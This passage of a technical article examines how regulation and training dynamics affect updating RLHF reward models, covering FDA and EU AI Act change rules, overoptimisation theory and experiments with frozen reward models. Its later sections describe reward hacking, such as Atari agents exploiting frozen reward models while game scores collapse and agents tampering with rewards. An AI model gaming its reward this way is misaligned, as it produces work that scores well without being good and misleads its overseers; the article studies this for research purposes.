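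Audit rules usually concern changes to a product that a regulator has already approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, regulates software intended for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. A manufacturer generally has to submit an authorised device for review again if it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

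Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its 2025 version describe what the plan should include: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers are legally required to make a new submission for significant changes that fall outside a plan.

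For each change, the methods cover data, retraining, performance tests and release. The manufacturer names the trigger for retraining, which may be a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data or a fixed interval. Any of these triggers would also suit updating a reward model. The manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria in advance and compares the new version with both the original and the latest one. Developers are not allowed to see the test data during training. If a change fails its test and the fault can't be traced to something outside the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

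A reward model used only in training is not itself a medical device, because it performs no function for patients or clinicians. The plan can still cover it indirectly. The FDA asks manufacturers which parts of the software and its training they intend to change, and its examples include loss functions and optimisation criteria. A reward model serves as an optimisation criterion when a policy is trained. A developer can therefore update the reward model in the laboratory at any time, but needs authorisation to release a policy whose training departs from the plan.

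Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. Skipping a planned change doesn't count as a departure, so an authorised refresh schedule doesn't oblige anyone to refresh.

### A hospital with and without a plan

Suppose a hospital group develops and sells software that reads a patient's notes and vital signs and drafts a recommendation to continue as before, call a doctor, or move the patient to intensive care. The FDA has authorised it as a device. The group trained the policy against a reward model fitted to clinicians' comparisons of draft recommendations. A year later, treatment practice has changed, and the group wants to retrain both models.

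In the first version of the story, the authorised plan includes a refresh every six months. Clinicians compare 2,000 pairs of drafts from the current policy, the group refits the reward model, and the policy trains against the result. Serious errors appeared in 4.0% of the original version's drafts. For a new version to be accepted, the group must show with 95% confidence that its rate is no more than one percentage point higher. The group tests each version on a separate sample of 5,000 cases.

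After the first refresh, the error rate is 3.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 1.3-point fall to a 0.1-point rise, so the new version passes. The group updates the labelling, informs users and files the results in its quality records, but doesn't need to make a new submission.

After the second refresh, the error rate is 4.8%. The measured rise of 0.8 points is below the one-point limit, but the interval runs from about zero to 1.6 points. The group can't rule out a rise above the limit, so it keeps the previous version in use. The reward-model score may well have gone up both times, so the criterion has to be based on something else.

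Suppose the group has no plan. It can still collect the same comparisons, refit the reward model and train the same policy in its laboratory, but it would probably need a new FDA submission for each release, or two a year on the same schedule. The group might refresh every three years instead. No rule forbids changing the reward model's weights, but the cost of revalidation would keep them frozen between refreshes.

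A third possibility, which may be the worst for the policy's quality, is that the plan allows regular policy training on new cases but specifies the reward model by version number. This looks cautious because it leaves fewer things to validate, but the policy can keep changing while the model that scores it stays the same. To add reward model updates, the group would have to modify the plan, which the FDA expects will generally require a new submission. The FDA would focus its review on the change, and a shorter form of submission may be available if well-established methods exist for evaluating it.

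| Step | Plan includes the refresh | Plan fixes the reward model | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect new comparisons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refit the reward model in the laboratory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release a policy trained against the new reward model | Allowed if it passes the tests | New submission likely | New submission likely |
| Release a policy trained further against the old reward model | Only if the plan lists this too | Allowed if it passes the tests | New submission likely |

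Even a good plan doesn't cover every change. One of the FDA's examples is a patient monitor that detects the onset of instability. After a planned retraining, the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability in advance. The plan doesn't cover that claim, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before advertising it. The hospital group would be in the same position if a refreshed policy turned out to be good at forecasting which patients will deteriorate. A plan that described only refitting the reward model also wouldn't cover replacing it with a different kind of judge.

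The plan should also cover the KL penalty. If the refreshed reward model's scores are twice as far apart, a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ restrains the policy only as much as 0.05 did before. If the plan fixes $\beta$ but allows a refresh, the penalty's effective strength can change unnoticed. The group can prevent this by rescaling the new scores to the old spread, or by listing the choice of $\beta$ among the planned changes.

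### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and software for selecting job applicants. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before selling it or putting it into service, and again after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

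The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to them don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits software that learns from its users better than it fits a policy that a team retrains twice a year. But the team can probably rely on the general definition, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

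Whether an update needs a new assessment is less certain if the provider didn't plan for it in advance. CERRE includes "post-training on new human feedback" among the changes that may alter a system's risks, and it considers routine retraining on new data of the same kind borderline. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future updates broadly in the first assessment. If they do need a new assessment, general EU product guidance doesn't require them to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

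Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act applies to AI systems that providers place on the market or put into service, and to general-purpose models placed on the market. A reward model that a developer uses only in training would normally be neither. The rules on data governance and documentation still cover how the provider trained a high-risk system, so an auditor may ask about the reward model. As under the FDA's rules, updating the reward model has no legal effect until the provider releases a policy trained against it. A general-purpose chat model usually has no earlier conformity assessment to compare with, so the rule on substantial modification doesn't lock its reward model.

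The Act may restrict the collection of new labels more directly than it restricts weights. It exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions". Developers often gather preferences by showing some users responses from an unreleased version, and CERRE notes that it is unclear how much of this the exemption covers. The Act allows such tests for high-risk systems under certain conditions. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by paying annotators to compare responses to prompts written for the purpose.

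Hospitals that buy their software have a further reason not to retrain it. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. This could happen to a hospital that retrained a supplier's policy on its own clinicians' preferences. It would be safer to give the preference comparisons to the supplier for a planned update, if patient confidentiality allows.

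A planned update to one system can also make others less reliable. In a hypothetical example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery. A second system uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other two systems were validated on the old estimates, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody changed them. A provider that updates a reward model should therefore test the systems that use the policy's output as well as the policy.

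### The postponed dates reward a frozen design

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex), they begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place.

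The amendment also keeps a grace period for older systems. If a provider has a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The provider can sell further units of the same model without a conformity assessment under the Act as long as the design stays the same. This gives providers a reason to stop making changes after August 2028, even if their software would benefit from an update.

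It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A supplier could argue that new weights in the same architecture do not change the design, while a regulator could reply that new training data and a new reward model altered how the system behaves. A cautious supplier might freeze both models to avoid the argument and keep its exemption, even though the Act would still allow the refresh if the supplier complied with the high-risk rules. Suppliers to public authorities gain less from a freeze, because their systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

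### Bank guidance is softer than its reputation

US banks used to validate their models under SR 11-7, supervisory guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it in April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

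The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's chat assistant, but it leaves unclear whether the reward model behind the assistant is covered. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to return a single score could meet that definition, even though the policy it trains is out of scope. A bank could argue instead that the reward model is only part of a generative system and therefore excluded. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, reports that the regulators still planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

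If the guidance applies, it gives a bank little reason to freeze a model. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, and its frequency depends partly on how often the model changes. When performance deteriorates, the Federal Reserve expects banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. It also lets them match the effort to a model's purpose and its effect on the business. A bank could reasonably give a light review to a reward model for an internal drafting tool and a fuller review to one that shapes advice to customers.

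A bank that requires full validation after every change has usually set that rule itself. Outside banking, cost can also keep a reward model from being updated. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists annotation, training and long-term maintenance among the practical costs of using one. A bank's model-risk committee can reduce its share of these costs by approving a refresh procedure once, with fixed tests and limits, and then checking each new version against them.

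## Why does a frozen reward model become less accurate as training goes on?

A frozen reward model gives a particular response the same score throughout policy training, but the responses it has to score change. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, the reward model's errors tend to grow, and more of them are overestimates.

A frozen reward model becomes less accurate partly because training changes the policy, which starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on (distribution shift). The reward model fits these responses poorly. Training also favours high-scoring responses, including ones that can score high because the reward model overrates them. Human preferences can change too, which makes even an accurate reward model out of date.

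### The best fit for one policy is not the best for the next

If the preference data come from the reference policy, unlimited data would lead to the weights with the lowest average loss on that policy's responses, $\theta^\circ$. The current policy's responses have their own best weights, $\theta^*$. Writing $L_\pi$ for the average loss on the current policy's responses, we have by definition

$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge L_\pi(\theta^*).$$

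*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama) argues that the two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when the current policy is still the reference policy. After that they differ, and more comparisons of the reference policy's responses can't close the gap.

The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces people's true preferences exactly. For example, suppose an answer of $\ell$ hundred words has quality $6\ell - \ell^2$, which peaks at 300 words, but the reward model can represent quality only as a straight-line function of length. The reference policy writes answers of 100 to 200 words. In that range an extra hundred words adds about 3 points of quality, so the best line has a slope of about 3, however many comparisons of such answers the reward model is trained on.

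Policy training then makes the answers longer. At 450 words the quality is 6.75, the same as at 150 words, but the frozen model's score has risen by 9. For answers of 400 to 500 words, the best-fitting line would fall by about 3 points per hundred words, so the frozen model now rewards extra length that makes the answers worse.

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training. (Their remedy, importance weighting, gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses.)

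Now suppose the reward model can also represent curves of the form $b\ell + c\ell^2$. The true values, $b = 6$ and $c = -1$, give the best fit at every length. Training on enough comparisons of short answers would recover these values, and the model would then score a 450-word answer correctly even if its training data contained none of that length. When the model can express the true preferences, its accuracy depends only on the coverage and size of the training sample.

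Those can still cause serious errors. Answers of 100 to 200 words give little information about the curvature, $c$. Suppose a fit to a small dataset gets the slope right at 150 words but estimates $c$ as −0.4. The fitted curve then peaks at 525 words, where the true quality is 3.9, well below the quality at the starting point. A few comparisons of long answers would have prevented this error.

A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the reference policy formally covers them all. But a response with a log-probability of −52 would appear about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ samples, so no preference dataset will contain it.

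It is hard to say which case describes a real reward model. Large neural networks can represent complicated patterns, but the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, which may not fit the preferences of people who disagree. A developer could check by training the reward model on more comparisons of the reference policy's responses. If accuracy on the current policy's responses keeps improving, the reward model had too little data. If it levels off, the developer needs comparisons of newer responses or a more flexible model.

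### How a small average error becomes a large one

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the damage that shift can do. They take scores between 0 and 1 and compare the learned reward with the true one. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied the preference data. Then the average error on the current policy's responses is at most

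$$C \cdot e, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

The ratio compares how likely a prompt and response are now with how likely they were in the preference data. $C$ is 1 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces something that was rare in that data.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses contains invented citations, and the reward model gives these a score of 1 when they deserve 0. All its other scores are right. The root-mean-square error is only 0.03, and a test on 300 held-out comparisons would more likely than not contain no such response. If policy training raises the share of these responses to a half, the average error becomes 0.5. Here $C$ is 15.8 and the bound is also 0.5, so the worst case the theory allows can happen. This change moves the policy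 less than 3 nats from the reference policy.

Low training error in the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The error is an average over old responses, weighted by how often the old policy produced them, and policy training can make the worst of those responses much more common. Ackermann and colleagues note that others, including Fluri and colleagues (2025), had already discussed overoptimisation as a consequence of distribution shift.

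Prompts can shift too. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. If medical questions made up 5% of the prompts in the preference data but 40% of those the policy now answers, the prompt factor is 1.9, even if the policy hasn't changed. If one kind of response has also risen from 1% to 25% of the policy's output, the response factor is 2.6. Together, the two factors allow the average error to reach 4.9 times the training error. A hospital that buys a general assistant could face the shift in prompts on the day it installs it.

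A developer can't calculate the bound in practice, because $e$ depends on the true reward, which preference labels don't show directly. The bound is more useful for deciding which data to collect. More labels on the kind of response the reward model was trained on can reduce $e$, while labels on responses closer to the current policy's reduce $C$. Testing the policy on more prompts reduces neither $e$ nor $C$, because it only gives a more precise measurement of a score that may be wrong.

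### Optimisation finds the overrated responses

Shift explains why errors grow, but it doesn't explain why they are mostly overestimates. For that we need selection.

Suppose a policy produces 100 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average about zero across the 100 responses, but the response with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, which is about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 responses it would be about 3.2, and with 10,000 about 3.9.

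In reality some of the responses would be better than others. Suppose quality also varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. The top score among 100 responses is then about 3.5 above average, of which about 1.8 is quality and 1.8 is error. Selection has improved the response, but only by half as much as the score suggests. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for independent normal errors. With both averages set to zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

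$$s \cdot \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Selection on independent normal errors can therefore explain why the gap between score and quality widens, but not why quality falls. Gold scores eventually fell in their experiments, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution.

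In a real training run, both causes act at once. Choosing the best of 100 responses already moves the policy 3.6 nats from where it started, towards responses the reward model overrates. A random move of the same size would lead to underrated responses about as often as overrated ones.

Freezing makes this worse because the reward model makes the same errors at every update. If it overrates confident answers, each update makes them a little more common, and the next update rewards them again. Retraining the reward model on new labels changes which responses it overrates. The policy can learn to exploit the new errors too, but that takes more training.

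Selection also makes some mistakes much more costly than others. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a judge that marks each response right or wrong, with a developer who picks among the responses marked right. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are really correct and $\alpha$ the share of wrong responses that the judge passes. If the judge never rejects a correct response, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

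$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of candidates grows. With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is 68%, and no number of extra candidates will improve it. If the judge instead rejects half of the correct responses but never passes a wrong one, the chance approaches 100%. The developer just needs more candidates. Ordinary accuracy on held-out data doesn't distinguish these two kinds of mistake.

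Agrawal and colleagues study process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One widely used model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of the correct steps in a benchmark but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this partly to imbalanced training data: in one large public dataset, 73% of steps were correct but only 14% of complete solutions were. If a judge of whole responses accepted wrong answers as often, the limit in the example above would be 38%, little better than picking at random.

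Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also favours overrated responses. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its probability by $e^5$, or about 148, relative to an equally good response that the reward model scores correctly.

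### The scaling law of 2022

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would describe the rise and fall of the gold score. They trained GPT-3 policies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and found that the following curve fitted well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, KL is the distance from that policy in nats, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the experiment. The gain grows with $d$ at first, but the $b \ln d$ term gradually slows that growth and eventually makes the gain fall.

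To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The gain at the peak is $b \cdot d_{\text{peak}}$. It returns to zero when $\ln d = a/b$, which is at $d = e \cdot d_{\text{peak}}$. Since KL is the square of $d$, the policy has lost all its improvement when KL reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

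If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, for example, the gain peaks near 106 nats and returns to zero near 786 nats.

| KL from the starting policy (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 2.92 |
| 106 | 3.09 |
| 200 | 2.90 |
| 400 | 2.03 |
| 786 | 0 |

The curve is flat around its peak. Between 50 and 200 nats the gain stays within about 6% of the maximum, so a developer who knew the curve wouldn't need to stop at exactly the right moment. But the position of the peak depends heavily on $b$. It would be at 403 nats with $b = 0.25$ and at 41 nats with $b = 0.35$, so a stopping point that suited one reward model could be far too late for another.

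Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different kinds of error. The reward model's own score rises roughly in a straight line with $d$, and they interpret the difference between its slope and $a$ as the effect of selecting on noise. They think $b$ mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar responses. In their reinforcement learning runs, a larger reward model had a smaller $b$ but about the same $a$, so the true score peaked later and at a higher value. More preference data also helped, although the constants didn't change in a clean pattern as data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance.

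A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only two sizes of a model family from 2020. Gao and colleagues warned that the law might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

The formula also can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose it by trying different curves on their data, so it is better seen as a good description of their experiments than as a law derived from theory.

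### What later work found about the law

The formula also fits some methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Training on a fixed set of comparisons therefore seems to be enough to cause overoptimisation, even without a separate reward model.

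*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses the question that Gao and colleagues left open, namely how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Its theory treats the qualities of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can improve on the starting policy by more than

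$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Two limits restrict how much true reward a policy can gain over the reference policy, and the lower one applies. First, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of rewards under the reference policy. Second, $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of responses compared, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the second limit and risks overoptimisation.

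More data raises the ceiling only slowly. With $p = 1$, the ceiling is $4.7\sigma$ for 30,000 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises it by about 10%.

The experiments support this slow growth. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each produced. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in $\ln M$ explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for a logarithm.

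These tests chose or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement, so a KL budget of 11 nats derived from 30,000 comparisons gives a developer little help in deciding where to stop a PPO run.

The theory also assumes that someone chose which responses to compare without knowing how good they were, as with a dataset collected once, before training. In a refresh, however, annotators compare responses from a policy that earlier training has already steered towards better ones. The ceiling therefore applies to a frozen dataset, and the paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

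### When a KL penalty fails

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. For policies that had moved the same distance from the reference policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

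Suppose the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of it overrating a response by more than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a million, and their average size is 2,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by about 20. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.08 nats, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.008, far too small to offset the gain.

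Rarer, larger errors can produce the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. Errors above 100,000 occur once in ten billion responses. A policy that produces them 0.01% of the time also gains about 20 points, and its KL divergence is 0.001 nats. The gain can therefore stay the same, or grow, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and the responses get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

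With light-tailed errors this can't happen. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within 0.08 nats could raise its average error by at most 0.4. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the quality of the optimal policy rise without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It failed in the length example, where the size of the error depended on the same feature as the quality.

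Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked approximately normal. Scores for random token strings were consistent with a light tail, though less clearly in the larger model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highest. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

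Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main reason frozen reward models fail today, but two models from 2023 are a small sample. The tests also measured the models' scores, not their errors, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

A different penalty would avoid the problem in theory. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large changes in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty also kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than KL did.

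The two policies in the example have KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.001 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for both. It is closely related to Tang and colleagues' factor $C$, which is about 10 for both policies. KL averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so it barely rises when something becomes much more likely but remains rare. $C$ is much more sensitive to such an increase because it averages the square of the change. A developer who monitors only KL could therefore miss the most damaging kind of shift.

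Regularly retraining the reward model wouldn't necessarily catch such a policy either. If annotators compare 2,000 pairs of its responses, a fault that appears in 1% of responses will turn up about 40 times, but one that appears in 0.01% will probably not turn up at all.

### When people change their minds

A frozen reward model also becomes less accurate when the true preferences change, even on the responses in its own training data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt changes in circumstances as reasons preferences change, and points out that alignment methods often treat one set of values as a permanent target.

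This kind of error depends on how much time has passed, not on the number of training steps. Preferences usually change little during a two-week run, but a company that reuses the same reward model for three years may be training its policy on outdated medical or legal advice. A KL penalty doesn't help, because the reference policy is just as old. Held-out comparisons from the original dataset don't help either, because their labels are also out of date.

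*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how stable people's choices are over a short period. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and faced six of the choices repeatedly within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same question changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. People changed their answers more often on the harder choices, in which each patient had several advantages.

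Much of this is probably noise from people getting tired or distracted, which a reward model should ignore. But some participants also changed how they made decisions, for instance by considering fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. Models trained on participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable, and their predictions for the least stable people got worse over time.

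Noise in people's labels is often hard to tell from a real change of mind. If someone chose patient A in March and patient B in April, the two labels alone don't show whether they reconsidered or clicked carelessly. In either case, retraining on the latest labels would treat the switch as a real change, while a frozen reward model would ignore it. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer needs to know why people's answers changed before deciding which answers to follow.

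Developers can also use a training method that assumes preferences will change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to preferences that drift over time, and the adapted version outperformed standard DPO on synthetic data. The method still needs some recent labels, because old comparisons can't reflect preferences that people formed later.

The policy may be one cause of the change in preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes earlier research on recommender systems, which can gain an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If a chat assistant's style gradually changes what its users like, new labels will partly reflect the assistant's influence. A frozen reward model at least records what people preferred before they used the assistant.

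## What happened in experiments that froze the reward model?

Six studies compare a frozen reward model with one that was updated during policy training. The frozen model usually led to a worse policy, but how much worse varied widely. In some runs the policy collapsed and ended up worse than when it started, while in others it kept improving and finished a little below the policy trained with the updated model. Most of the collapses happened when the learned reward was the policy's main source of feedback. When a program also checked whether the policy had completed its task, policies trained with a frozen model performed fairly well.

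### Endless volleys in Pong

The earliest of these experiments predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play seven Atari games. A labeller compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a reward model learned from these comparisons while the agent trained on the reward model's scores.

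The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one version, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In these tests, a program labelled each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true score. It supplied 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game, and the researchers averaged the results of three to five runs.

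The agents whose reward model was trained only on early comparisons did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up very long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. When the comparisons continued throughout training, the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the real game score.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen reward model was also trained on worse data. The first comparisons in this method show an untrained agent that moves at random. Such an agent loses nearly every point in Pong, so the reward model would have been trained on many examples of losing a point and very few of winning one. That imbalance alone could explain the volleys. Chat assistant developers start from a fine-tuned model that already writes reasonable answers, so their first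 batch of preference data covers good responses much better.

### A reward model that worked for one agent and failed the next

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a fairer test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games, using an expert's recorded play and 6,800 comparisons. Of the compared pairs, 500 came from the agent before the main training began, and the rest came from it over the next 50 million steps. Every 100,000 steps, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

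They then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, and in three it did much worse. This happened even though the reward model had already learned from comparisons of skilled play, which might have helped the new agent learn faster.

| Game | Score with an updated reward model | Score when trained on the true game score | Effect of freezing |
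|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | No significant gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No significant gain |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No significant gain |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Much worse |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | No significant gain |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Much worse |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | No significant gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No significant gain |

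Ibarz and colleagues show the frozen arm's scores only in a chart, so the last column gives their description. In the three bad cases, the predicted reward climbed during training while the game score plummeted. The most striking case is Private Eye, where agents trained with an updated reward model averaged a higher score than an agent trained on the game's own points, but a new agent trained with a frozen reward model from the same experiments scored poorly.

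The researchers trace the loopholes partly to timing. Predicted and true rewards agreed well in most games over 1,000 steps of play, but less closely over 25 steps. If a reward model gives credit just before an agent picks up a treasure, for example, the agent might learn to approach the treasure and back away repeatedly, collecting the predicted reward each time without touching it.

When training continued with new comparisons, the labeller could mark down reward hacking as soon as it became common. The updated arm also had periods in which the predicted reward rose while the score fell, especially with noisy labels, but these were temporary, and reward hacking persisted only in the frozen arm. Updates didn't have to be constant. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, and in other runs, where people did the labelling, new labels arrived only about once every 1.2 million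 steps.

The frozen reward model came from the best run, which should have favoured the frozen arm, so the three failures are more convincing. But the experiment tested only one kind of freezing, in which a second policy trains from scratch against a reward model built for the first. This is closer to reusing last year's reward model for a new assistant than to stopping reward model updates halfway through a run. The second policy may explore parts of the game that the first never reached and that therefore have no labels.

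*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) suggests when freezing a reward model is safe. In its small simulated environments, the agent sees a reward that it can tamper with, and the researchers freeze a reward model fitted to earlier, untampered experience. Freezing was enough when the model already captured the true reward, but when it didn't, the agent hacked the model and performance collapsed. Updating the model would not have helped in that case, because it would have learned from the tampered reward.

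### Collapse at step 120

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) report the clearest collapse in a language model. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, VerifyRM, takes the problem, the policy's response and the correct answer, and scores the response's correctness between 0 and 1. On a benchmark of such judgements it was 89.4% accurate, better than rival models several times its size.

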